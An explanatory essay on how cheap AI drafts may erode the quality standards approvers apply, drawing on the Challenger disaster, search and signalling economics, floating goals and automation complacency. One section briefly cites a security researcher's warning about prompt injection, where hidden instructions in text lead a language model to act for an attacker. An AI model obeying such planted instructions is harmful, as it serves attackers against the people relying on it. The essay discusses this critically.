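# How cheap AI output changes what organizations accept as good enough

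## What does it mean for a quality bar to drift?

Somebody usually approves a piece of work before it leaves an organization. For example, an editor passes a report, a senior programmer passes a change to the code, or a doctor signs a clinical note. The quality bar is the lowest quality of work that the organization accepts at this step. The bar drifts when the standard people apply changes gradually, without anyone deciding to change it and with few people noticing. Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce a first version of nearly all such work within minutes. The worry is that the bar has begun to drift down, with approvers accepting work they would once have sent back.

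Approval rates alone do not show whether a quality bar has drifted. Suppose a team approved 70% of drafts last year and approves 85% now. The drafts may have improved. Reviewers may be checking less and missing faults they used to find, or checking as carefully as before but tolerating more of what they find. Or managers may have deliberately lowered the standard, perhaps because the drafts now go only to colleagues instead of clients.

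An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that last year 40 of every 100 drafts had a fault serious enough to send them back, and that reviewers caught and returned 30 of those and never returned a sound draft. They therefore approved 70 drafts, ten of them by mistake. The table shows how approvals rise from 70 to 85 under each explanation, with faults always counted by last year's standard.

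| | Faulty drafts | Faulty drafts noticed | Drafts sent back | Faulty drafts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 40 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Better drafts | 20 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Less checking | 40 | 15 | 15 | 25 |
| More tolerance | 40 | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| New policy | 40 | 30 | 15 | 25 |

A manager who watches only the approval rate sees 85 each time, even though the number of faulty drafts going out has either halved or more than doubled. More tolerance and a new policy have the same figures in every column. Only their history distinguishes them, because a new policy starts with a decision that others can find, defend or reverse, while tolerance grows without anyone deciding that it should.

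So only less checking and more tolerance can count as drift, and only when nobody decided on them. If a manager tells reviewers to read one draft in five, checking falls, but this is a policy rather than drift, whether or not it is sensible. The explanations will also overlap in real teams. If drafts get somewhat better and reviewers relax as a result, the approval rate rises for both reasons.

### The terms

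A quality bar drifts when the standard people apply in approving work changes. This working bar can differ from the written bar, which is set out in the organization's rules or policy. For instance, the policy may require reviewers to look up every source a report cites, while in practice they look up only the sources that seem odd. Few people notice the drift, partly because the written bar can stay the same throughout.

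Scrutiny is the time and effort a reviewer spends checking a piece of work before accepting it, whether or not they find a fault. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell faulty work from sound work. It tends to drop when scrutiny does, but it also depends on how well the reviewer knows the subject and how hard the fault is to spot. Tiredness lowers sensitivity too, but that isn't drift, because reviewers recover after a night's sleep.

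The criterion is how much evidence of a fault a reviewer needs before rejecting or correcting the work. If two editors both notice that a sales figure looks too high, the one with the stricter criterion sends the report back with a query, while the more lenient one lets it go unless something proves the figure wrong. The terms sensitivity and criterion come from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that has a formula for each, so researchers can estimate them separately. In the table, less checking is a loss of sensitivity, and more tolerance is a more lenient criterion.

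An escaped error is one that was present at review and got through, whether the reviewer missed it or saw it and shrugged.

A quality bar can also drift upwards. In TechTarget's *How AI in enterprise software redefines work quality*, Ganesh Kompella, whose company supplies other firms with part-time technology chiefs, argues that AI has moved "good enough" up a notch or two, and that most organizations "haven't consciously acknowledged it". This is a practitioner's impression without measurements to support it, but many complaints that standards are collapsing lack measurements too. Kompella also argues that AI lifts the weakest work to a common level of polish, which makes it harder to see who understands the subject.

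### Normalization of deviance

Much of the thinking about how standards slip comes from the Challenger accident. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA came to approve the flight and described "an incremental descent into poor judgment". She called the process normalization of deviance. People in an organization grow so used to something their standards ruled out that they stop seeing it as a departure.

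In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, an interview published forty years after the accident, Vaughan recalls expecting to find misconduct by managers who broke rules under pressure. Instead, she found in the archives that the agency had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it.

The fault was in the joints of the booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard was no damage. When the boosters came back from a flight, engineers took them apart and sometimes found a burned ring. Each time, they analyzed the damage and presented a case for flying again to a Flight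 Readiness Review, the series of formal meetings that cleared each launch. The review accepted the case and the shuttle flew.

The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with an O-ring eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches, and nobody raised the damage at the top-level review for the next flight. In February 1984, two more joints showed erosion. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion still sealed. NASA relied on that margin of 0.005 inches to accept damage that the design had not allowed for. After a very cold launch in January 1985, engineers found soot behind a primary ring, which meant that gas had got past it. Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable".

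In June 1985, engineers opened a nozzle joint from a space shuttle booster that had flown in April. The primary O-ring had never sealed, and they measured 0.171 inches of erosion on it, nearly double the calculated maximum. The backup ring had eroded too, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, imposed a launch constraint, which required the program to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint for every later flight, including Challenger's last. When the Presidential Commission asked him what a constraint meant, Mulloy said that reviewers asked whether the latest damage was "within our experience base".

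The experience base in that answer was the damage that earlier flights had survived, so each time NASA accepted more damage, it widened the range it would accept on the next flight, and it stopped comparing the rings with an undamaged one. Vaughan's chapter in *NASA Cultures* (2006) adds that engineers worked out a safety margin after they had seen the first damage, and by that margin the joint could tolerate more. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the experience base to an "elastic waistband". The board was investigating the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, and found the same pattern in how NASA had grown used to foam breaking off the fuel tank over the years. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter of the report, so it isn't quite independent confirmation.

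The damage did not get steadily worse, which would have been easier to spot. The 1981 erosion remained the worst anyone found on a primary ring in the joints between booster segments. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how a clean flight would follow a damaged one, which convinced engineers that their latest fix had worked. Other incidents, like the cold launch, seemed too unusual to recur. Some damage appeared so often that it began to look like normal operation.

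Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that the standard for the shuttle's main engines had slipped in the same way. According to his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the early rule seems to have required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. American aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. But when cracks appeared after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the limit was set at 1,375 seconds, without the factor of two. The next argument was that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure. "With this definition no engine has yet failed," Feynman writes. Inspectors could still see cracks as well as before, but under this definition they no longer counted them as failures.

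Feynman compared relying on past successful flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a roulette player knows death may be close, while NASA staff, judging one launch at a time, believed they had the problem under control. Feynman's comparison is fair as a description of the physical risk, but the board's account explains drift better, because people who knew they were gambling would have noticed the standard changing.

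Challenger is an awkward model of drift because NASA's acceptances were signed decisions. In March 1983 officials even signed a waiver of the rule that critical systems must have a working backup. But an organization can drift even with a complete file of approvals. Each of NASA's signatures covered one step, and nobody ever decided that the standard should go from no erosion to a ring that had failed to seal.

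Relaxing a standard doesn't always lead to an accident. Engineers who learn that a part is tougher than they thought should change the rule, and from the inside that change looks much the same as normalization. Challenger and Columbia are famous because they ended badly, while no commission investigates the exceptions that turn out fine. Checking each new exception against the original standard and the reasons for departing from it helps to tell learning from drift, but NASA's reviews no longer included that comparison.

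### From O-rings to AI output

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), quotes and endorses his essay. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although the models do not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is involved. More and more systems let that output trigger consequential actions. This usually goes well, so over time organizations become less careful or skip human oversight because "it worked last time", and they mistake the lack of a successful attack for security.

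His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Applying the argument to ordinary mistakes in reports or code extends it beyond that concern. The passage Willison quotes relies on an analogy and contains no figures on how much less careful people have become.

Willison's own writing offers a small example. The blog post *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* quotes his earlier "golden rule" for serious AI-assisted programming, which was to add no code to a project unless he could explain to somebody else exactly what it did. In October 2025, he suspected that working well with coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) meant learning when not to review every line closely, which he found "deeply uncomfortable" (Willison, 2025). By May 2026, he admitted in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are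 getting closer than I’d like* that he no longer reviewed every line, even in software for other people to use (Willison, 2026). He sees "an element of the normalization of deviance" in this.

This is only Willison's account, and an unusually self-aware one, so if his standard has drifted, he noticed. One reason he gives for checking less is that the agents had become more reliable, which NASA could not have said about its seals. Because the drafts improved as he checked them less, his account cannot show whether more errors now get through. Willison compares the agents to another team in a large company, whose image-resizing service he would use without reading its code. But it bothers him that an agent, unlike that team, has no reputation to lose.

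Rehberger's analogy applies when people rely on past success instead of checking. An approval that causes no visible trouble makes the next one easier. This can happen while everyone follows the procedure, because a reviewer who skims for one minute presses the same button as one who reads for thirty.

The comparison with NASA fails because NASA's engineers knew about the fault. They had given it a tracking number and measured its depth in thousandths of an inch, and Vaughan stresses that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and its history. The approver of an AI-written report often doesn't know that an error exists, since a paragraph citing a study that nobody ever published looks as sound as the one before it. NASA mostly relaxed its criterion for acceptable damage that it could see, whereas a hurried reviewer of AI text mostly loses sensitivity to errors and doesn't see the evidence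 of them accumulate.

Feedback also differs between the two cases. NASA's engineers could not see the rings during a flight, as Columbia Magazine notes, but they could inspect them once the boosters came back. The person who approves a market report may never learn of an error in it. However, NASA did not redesign the joint before the accident, so a run of safe flights was a poor reason to trust it more. AI models do get replaced by better ones, so a reviewer who checks less this year than last may be responding correctly to better work. The analogy gives a reason to look for drift in AI review, but it doesn't show that drift is happening.

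### What reaches the approver

AI output usually looks like finished work when it arrives. An analyst gets a complete draft report. A programmer gets a pull request, which is a proposed code change that others review before someone merges it into the main version. A reviewer may approve it without a written comment, which is called a silent approval. A doctor gets a clinical note to sign, drafted by an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to the visit. In each case, the person comes in at the end and can accept the work with a click.

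The AI's location also matters. TechTarget contrasts separate AI tools with AI built into the software where people already write and approve work. An employee using a separate tool has to copy the text across, which gives them a moment to judge it. Built-in AI removes that moment, and the text appears already formatted and in place.

AI has made work much faster to produce. Willison describes going from 200 lines of code a day to 2,000, and asks what else breaks when the development process was designed around the smaller number. In half an hour, he can now produce a project with a hundred commits, polished documentation and thorough tests. He says he can't tell by looking whether somebody labored over a project like that, even when it is his own. Reviewers used to take such polish as a sign of care, and could spend less time on work that had it.

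Some checking now takes less effort. Automated tests catch many mistakes in code without anyone reading it. But a test can only catch what somebody thought to test for, and much other work has no equivalent. A lawyer who wants to know whether a cited case supports the argument still has to find the case and read it, which takes as long for a brief written in ten minutes as for one written in two days.

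## Why would cheap output lower the bar instead of raising it?

Faster drafting ought to make an organization pickier. A manager may put up with a mediocre report if an analyst needs two days to write a replacement, but she can send it back if a replacement takes a minute. Standards will slip only if something outweighs this effect.

### Drafts as a search problem

Search theory, the part of economics that studies when to stop looking, makes the effect precise. *Economics of Information and Job Search* (McCall, 1970) applied it to unemployed people deciding which job offer to take. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) extended it to sources that differ in quality and in what they cost to inspect. When the sources are alike, the best strategy is to set a cutoff and stop at the first option that beats it.

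For an organization choosing among drafts, that cutoff is the quality bar, z. Let c be the cost of getting and checking one more draft, measured in the same units as quality. If the best draft so far is exactly at the bar, the organization should be indifferent between accepting it and trying again, so z is the quality at which the expected gain from one more draft equals c.

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Another draft beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it is better by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain is the product of the two, so

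c = (1 − z)²/2, which gives z = 1 − √(2c).

Say a draft costs 0.06 to produce and 0.02 to check. Then c is 0.08 and the bar is 0.6. When AI makes production free, c falls to 0.02 and the bar rises to 0.8.

| | Production costs 0.06 | Production is free |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking one draft | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Quality bar | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average quality of accepted work | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Drafts checked for each one accepted | 2.5 | 5 |
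| Checking cost for each one accepted | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The cost of checking keeps the bar from rising all the way to 1, but it doesn't push the bar below where it started. With free production, the bar would fall below that point only if a check cost more than 0.08, four times the old figure.

The bar also depends on how much drafts vary in quality. Weitzman showed that it rises when the best possible results improve, even if the average stays the same, because a searcher can discard the bad results. Drafts of similar quality lower it. If the AI's drafts all fall between 0.4 and 0.6, the bar is about 0.51, even with free production, because another try will hardly improve on the last. There is some evidence that AI makes work more alike. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI story ideas helped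 the least creative writers most and made the stories more similar.

But Weitzman's strategy is to search the source with the highest cutoff, which in this example is still the human writers, at 0.6 against 0.51 for AI drafts. An organization following it would end up with the lower bar only if it switched to AI drafts for convenience or no longer had the writers.

Weitzman warned that the rule's optimality "depends more crucially than might be supposed" on the model's simplifying assumptions. Several of those assumptions are a poor fit for reviewing AI drafts.

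### Review time is scarce

In the table, the reviewer checks twice as many drafts for each one accepted. This is possible in the model because the organization can buy as many checks as it likes at 0.02 each. Most organizations can't, because only a few of their people know enough to approve the work, and those people have other things to do.

Suppose one reviewer can check 100 drafts a week. With the bar at 0.6, she approves 40 of them. At the new bar of 0.8 she would approve only 20, and she would have to check 200 drafts to approve 40. If her colleagues, who now write much faster, expect 80 approvals a week, she has to accept four drafts out of five, which lowers the bar to 0.2. She could instead skim 400 drafts and approve the 80 that look best, but she would be less able to tell good drafts from bad ones, and some of those 80 would be worse than they look.

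The search formula still works here if the cost of a check includes the other work it displaces. A bar of 0.2 corresponds to a cost of 0.32 per draft. Drafts are now free to produce, but the queue has raised the cost of checking each one to sixteen times the reviewer's nominal cost.

Hiring more reviewers would help, but slowly. Saunders notes that people learned to judge work largely by producing it, so an organization that has AI write its drafts may train fewer future reviewers. He presents this as a risk supported by some early evidence.

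Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites figures that show this squeeze at scientific journals. Submissions to the publisher Springer Nature grew by more than 30% in 2025, to 3.1 million. On one large submission system, the share of review invitations that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Invitations on that system more than doubled over the eight years of data, so the number of reviews people agreed to write probably didn't fall, but it didn't keep up with demand. The share of invitations accepted was also falling long before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the only cause.

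Achim models how an editor should respond. In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but the editor doesn't. Strong researchers can set themselves apart by taking on broader projects, which weaker researchers find harder to imitate. As producing work takes less effort, imitation gets easier, and the editor has to demand ever broader projects to keep the two groups apart. Broader projects take longer to review. Past some point, no finite amount of reviewer time is enough, so the editor treats different researchers more alike, and more of the scrutiny goes to weak work. Reviewers volunteer their time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science, so some of them withdraw, which makes the shortage worse.

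In this model, as production costs fall, the amount of verified knowledge eventually stops growing and may decline, even though the editor makes the best possible decisions throughout. This happens because the editor can't see quality directly. If the editor could, the same fall in costs would never reduce verified knowledge and might increase it. Achim also finds that total welfare could rise or fall, because society spends less on producing the research.

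*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can ignore a paper, spend effort verifying it, or trust it unchecked. In the model, as the effort of writing falls to zero, the share of papers anyone verifies also shrinks towards zero, and readers use a paper only if its author's reputation is above a fixed threshold. The bar then applies to the author instead of the paper, so readers will use a careless paper if they trust its author.

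But a shortage of reviewers doesn't have to lower the bar. According to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking new submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. It could do this because it didn't owe anyone an answer, whereas a reviewer inside a company usually can't refuse her colleagues' work for a month.

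### The author saves the time and the reviewer spends it

In the search model, the person who asks for another draft also checks it. In an organization, the author often asks for the draft and someone else checks it, and AI has mostly reduced the author's work.

Suppose an approval is worth 0.2 to the author. If a draft costs 0.06 to write, writing and submitting it is worthwhile only when the chance of approval is above 30%. If drafts are free, any chance of approval makes submitting worthwhile. Each submission still costs the reviewer 0.02, but the author doesn't bear that cost and has little reason to catch a mistake that the reviewer might catch.

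The law professors Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog include this imbalance in their definition of AI slop, describing it as output that "asymmetrically burdens recipients". Sag discusses their paper in *The unwritten and the unread*, written after he had spent a year reading some 60 to 80 submissions to two academic roundtables. Only one struck him as pure slop, but many others seemed to him to show signs of AI drafting, and he found that competent-sounding prose made a paper's contribution harder to judge. This is one reader's impression, but it suggests that the burden comes less from obvious rubbish than from passable work that has to be read in full to be assessed.

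Journals and research repositories have started to shift some of the burden back to authors through submission fees and quotas. A fee charges authors for every manuscript, while a quota makes them choose which ones to send. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, derives the condition under which quotas bring in work at least as valuable as fees do for the same amount of reviewing. However, a quota holds back an author who has an unusually good year, and a fee can price some authors out. A company could similarly limit how many drafts each employee may have waiting for review.

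Targets can make the imbalance worse. An organization can count reports or code changes every week, but not errors that nobody has found. If a manager orders a team to double its output, a reviewer who sends work back visibly delays the team, while the harm from approving faulty work stays hidden until the error surfaces, perhaps months later and in another department. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. The search model leaves this out because its searcher cares about quality and cost, and has no quota to fill.

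### Polish without effort

Polish is a useful sign of care only if careless people find it hard to fake. The core of the theory of signalling that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973 is that an action reveals ability when able people find it easier than others do.

In an invented example, a reviewer receives 100 drafts, of which 60 are sound and 40 have a serious fault. Before AI, 54 of the sound drafts and eight of the faulty ones were well polished. She read the 38 rough drafts closely and approved the 62 polished ones without a close reading, so eight faulty drafts passed. Now AI polishes all 100, and polish no longer helps her tell sound drafts from faulty ones. If she keeps the same habit, all 40 faulty drafts pass, even though she is no lazier or more tolerant than before and would describe her standard the same way.

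The best evidence that such a signal has failed comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before large language models spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After the models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion.

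Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the earlier market and simulated it without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers were still better off, by less than 1%, because wages fell by 5%.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) is more reassuring. Cui, Dias and Ye looked at more than five million applications from 2023, before and after Freelancer.com gave some of its members an AI tool that wrote cover letters at a click. The correlation between cover-letter tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers, while the correlation between workers' reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22%. The researchers found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, though they call this result preliminary.

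The two studies differ partly because the simulation removed the signal altogether, while real employers adapted within months. The employers' adaptation is evidence against the example, in which the reviewer never noticed that polish no longer indicated quality. But employers could use a reputation score that the platform calculated for them. A reviewer may know the author's record, or may have to read the draft. Job completion is also a coarse measure, because a finished website can still be a poor one.

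When polish becomes easier to produce, a review process that was harmless can become harmful even if reviewers judge papers as they always have. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models authors who divide their effort between substance and presentation, and journals whose reviewers reward both. In the model, a journal's approval encourages more substantive work than automated checks alone only if reviewers' reward for presentation, relative to substance, stays below a threshold. Making presentation easier lowers that threshold, because the same reward then draws more effort into polish. Bichler and Gopal suggest that journals commit to ignoring presentation, though journals would then lose any information that clear writing still carries about the work behind it.

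Hiring and publishing are only two of the cases. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists 50 kinds of communication that effort used to limit, including grant proposals, patent applications, insurance claims, recommendation letters and code contributions from strangers. The list, current to August 2026, ranks the evidence for each and flags claims that are contested or come from interested parties. Narayanan rates the cover-letter study as the best single piece of evidence in the project. His entry says AI use led to 51% more callbacks, but that figure comes from an older version of the study. In the November 2026 version, access to the tool raised callbacks by 5.2%, and the authors say this estimate isn't robust.

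The catalogue shows how many institutions relied on writing being hard work, but not how many lowered their standards once it became easier, because it collects cases in which AI threatens to overwhelm the recipients. Most of those recipients are also dealing with strangers, whereas an approver inside an organization usually knows who sent the draft.

### The floating standard

The effects so far could set in as soon as costs change. To explain a gradual slide, a theory also needs a standard that depends on its own past. Researchers in system dynamics, who simulate organizations as sets of feedback loops, call this a floating goal. People judge what is acceptable partly by what they have lately seen, so the standard moves towards recent performance:

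S(t+1) = S(t) + a(P(t) − S(t))

S(t) is the standard in month t, P(t) is the quality of the work accepted that month, and a, between 0 and 1, is how quickly people adjust. If a is 0, the standard never moves, and if a is 1, it equals the quality of the work accepted the month before.

Suppose the standard starts at 100 and each month moves 20% of the way toward the quality of the work that passes review. Suppose also that reviewers are always a little overloaded, so the work they pass is 10% below the current standard. In the first month they pass work at 90, and the standard drops to 98. The next month they pass work at 88.2, and the standard drops to about 96. It is at 78 after a year and 62 after two. Because the work was 10% below the current standard every month, nobody who compared the two saw anything get worse. NASA's "experience base" moved in much the same way.

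A temporary overload can also do lasting harm. Suppose a flood of drafts pushes quality down to 80 for three months. The standard falls from 100 to 96, then 93, then 90. When the flood ends, reviewers have time to meet the standard in full, but the standard is now 90. P then equals S, so the equation keeps the standard at 90.

Richard Cyert and James March described this kind of adjustment in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). In their account, an organization's goal depends on its previous goal, its own recent results and the results of organizations it compares itself with. If a firm and its competitors adopt the same AI tools at the same time, comparison with them won't show the firm that its own standard has slipped.

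The equation treats rises and falls alike, but people may not. Oliva and Sterman (2001) examined this in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, a study of a consumer-lending centre at a large British bank. They built a simulation of how the centre handled loan requests, including how managers set staffing and how employees responded to a backlog. They fitted it to the centre's records and checked it against interviews and observation. Under pressure, employees both worked longer hours and spent less time on each request.

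As employees spent less time on each request, the centre's standard for how long they should spend fell too. Oliva and Sterman found no comparable rise when the pressure eased, so in their simulation a temporary staff shortage permanently lowered service quality. Staffing decisions made this worse. Because employees were spending less time on each request, the centre seemed to need fewer people, and managers had less reason to hire the staff who could have restored the old standard.

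If people lower a standard more readily than they raise it, ordinary variation in the work is enough to bring it down. For example, if they adjust the standard by 20% of the gap when work falls short and 5% when work exceeds it, a month 10 points below the standard lowers it by 2 points, while a month 10 points above raises it by only half a point.

This evidence comes from one lending centre, long before language models, and time per request measures scrutiny rather than errors. But the centre's employees, like many reviewers of AI drafts, had more work than they could handle properly and some freedom over how long to spend on each piece.

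A floating standard can also rise. If AI improves the work that gets through, people will come to expect more, as Kompella believes they already do. But standards may rise for some aspects of quality and fall for others. Reviewers notice better prose at once, so their standard for prose rises, but they learn about wrong figures late or never. They may therefore grow stricter about style while checking facts less carefully.

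The slide also stops if something fixed pulls the standard back up. Suppose that each month the standard in the first example also moves a tenth of the way back towards a written bar of 100. It then settles at about 83. Even a weak habit of going back to the written bar helps, but only if reviewers compare actual work with it.

### When accepting less is the right choice

The old bar was sometimes too high. Organizations often set it when a second draft was expensive and a mistake was hard to undo.

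A simple calculation shows why lowering the bar can make sense. Suppose a check takes 30 minutes and finds a serious fault in one draft out of 20. The organization then spends ten hours on checking for every fault it catches. That is worthwhile only if catching the fault before release saves more than ten hours, or the equivalent in money or harm, over fixing it later. It clearly is for a contract or a dosage, but not for a note to colleagues who will spot the mistake and reply within the hour. Better drafts strengthen the case for checking less, since at one fault in 100 drafts each catch takes 50 hours. Cheaper ways of finding faults after release, such as automated monitoring, also strengthen it.

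Rejecting work has downsides that are easy to overlook. Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, calls slop "a byproduct" of greatly expanded production. It argues that cheap production also lets people try things that were once too expensive to justify, and predicts a golden age of creativity. The prediction is an opinion, but the point about experiments applies to ordinary firms. A team that can build ten rough prototypes in a week and discard nine shouldn't review each one as if customers depended on it.

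The legal scholar John McGinnis, whose paper Sag also discusses, objects to treating effort as valuable in itself. "Unaided labor is a means, not the end," he writes, and he argues that an article is no better because it was hard to produce. He still expects authors to verify their material claims and stand behind their judgments. Sag replies that this doesn't address the volume of work readers now face. Both can be right, because a draft that took little effort may deserve approval, but a reviewer still needs time to find out whether it does.

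Setting a lower bar for releasing work makes sense only under fairly demanding conditions. Someone downstream must be likely to notice a fault before other work builds on it. Fixing the fault must also undo the harm, as correcting a web page does but apologizing to a patient doesn't. The people harmed by missed errors should have a say in the decision, or a team will save its own time by leaving its customers to deal with the errors.

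The faults also have to be independent enough for later checks to catch them. *AI-Augmented Research* models a field in which readers and journals use AI to help judge papers. In this setting, errors from a shared AI model can take over the field's consensus once AI writes a large enough share of the literature. An organization that drafts and checks with the same AI model runs a similar risk, because the model may miss the kinds of errors it makes.

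The conditions that justify a lower standard can change without anyone revisiting the decision. A manager may reasonably decide that internal summaries don't need source checks, because colleagues know the subject and will catch mistakes. Six months later, someone pastes one of those summaries into a proposal for a client, who assumes the firm has checked it.

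## Why do reviewers miss more errors when most output is good?

When an AI makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the ones it still makes. The number that get through is the product of three things:

escaped errors = items reviewed × share with an error × share of errors missed

Suppose a team reviews 100 items, 10% of them contain an error, and reviewers miss 20% of the errors. Two errors get through review. Then a better AI cuts the share of faulty items to 2%, but the team now produces 300 items, and the reviewers, who rarely find anything, miss half of the errors. Three errors get through, even though the error rate is a fifth of what it was.

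| | Items | With an error | Errors missed | Escaped errors | Escaped per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 100 | 10% | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Better AI, same reviewing | 300 | 2% | 20% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Better AI, weaker reviewing | 300 | 2% | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| Better AI, no reviewing | 300 | 2% | 100% | 6 | 2 |

The total number of missed errors rises only because volume rises too. With 100 items, the better AI would make two errors, so even reviewers who missed both would do no worse than before. With 300 items, it would make six, and the total rises once reviewers miss more than a third of them. Each item is still safer than it used to be, with one escaped error per 100 instead of two, so a client who buys a single report is better off, but the firm that has to answer for all of them has more errors to deal with.

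The jump from 20% to 50% is invented. Whether real reviewers get that much worse depends on how they react when errors are very rare.

### Relying on the machine

Automation complacency means checking a machine's output less because it is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on it and finds that it appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

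Automation bias is a closely related problem in which people rely on the machine's advice instead of checking for themselves. This leads to omission errors, where they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where they follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent this bias, and that attention plays a central part in both problems.

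An experiment by Skitka, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows how large the effect can be. Eighty students used a joystick to track a target in a flight simulation while also watching a map and four gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions on which button to press. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for six others.

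Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed an average of 3.92 out of six, although the correct reading was on the screen. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%.

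Skitka's results don't include the number of false alarms, which is needed to calculate sensitivity. But a gauge in the red zone is hard to mistake for anything else, so a student who missed one probably wasn't looking, and less scrutiny lowers sensitivity.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right because of the aid when it worked, and about six fewer when it failed. The aid would have stopped improving their overall score if it had failed on about one event in five, assuming that they kept relying on it just as much. Many AI drafting tools may well fail less often than that, but a complacent reviewer still lets through errors that only she could have caught.

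The closest parallel in office work is a tool that highlights doubtful claims in its own draft. A reviewer who checks those claims and skims the rest will catch more of the errors in them but miss more of the errors elsewhere.

### Searching for something rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a machine's advice. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of searches with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that professionals, including radiologists and airport security officers, are also susceptible.

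The same arithmetic applies here as in the AI example. If 50% of 1,000 searches contained a target, people would miss 35 of 500 targets. At 1%, they would miss three of ten. Their miss rate would be about four times as high, but they would miss far fewer targets in total. They would have to do almost twelve times as many searches at 1% to miss 35 targets again.

Reviewers could miss more errors because they are worse at telling faulty items from sound ones (lower sensitivity) or because they need stronger evidence before they flag an item (a more lenient criterion). Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms. Let H be the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags and F the share of sound items she flags by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve.

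sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of faulty drafts and 10% of sound ones. Her sensitivity is 2.1 and her criterion is 0.2. A year later, she flags only 50% of faulty drafts and fewer than 2% of sound ones. Her sensitivity is still 2.1, but her criterion has risen to 1.1. She can still tell good drafts from bad equally well, but she needs stronger evidence before she flags one. If she flagged 50% of faulty drafts and still flagged 10% of sound ones, her sensitivity would have dropped to 1.3.

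In laboratory searches, making targets rare mostly changes people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "no target", a very large effect. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell whether a target was present, changed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. Researchers call the criterion shift "conservative" because searchers become reluctant to report anything, but when an organization reviews work for errors, the same reluctance makes its standard for approval more lenient.

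The true shift may be smaller than reported. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. The finding on sensitivity also has exceptions. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reported that prevalence changed both measures.

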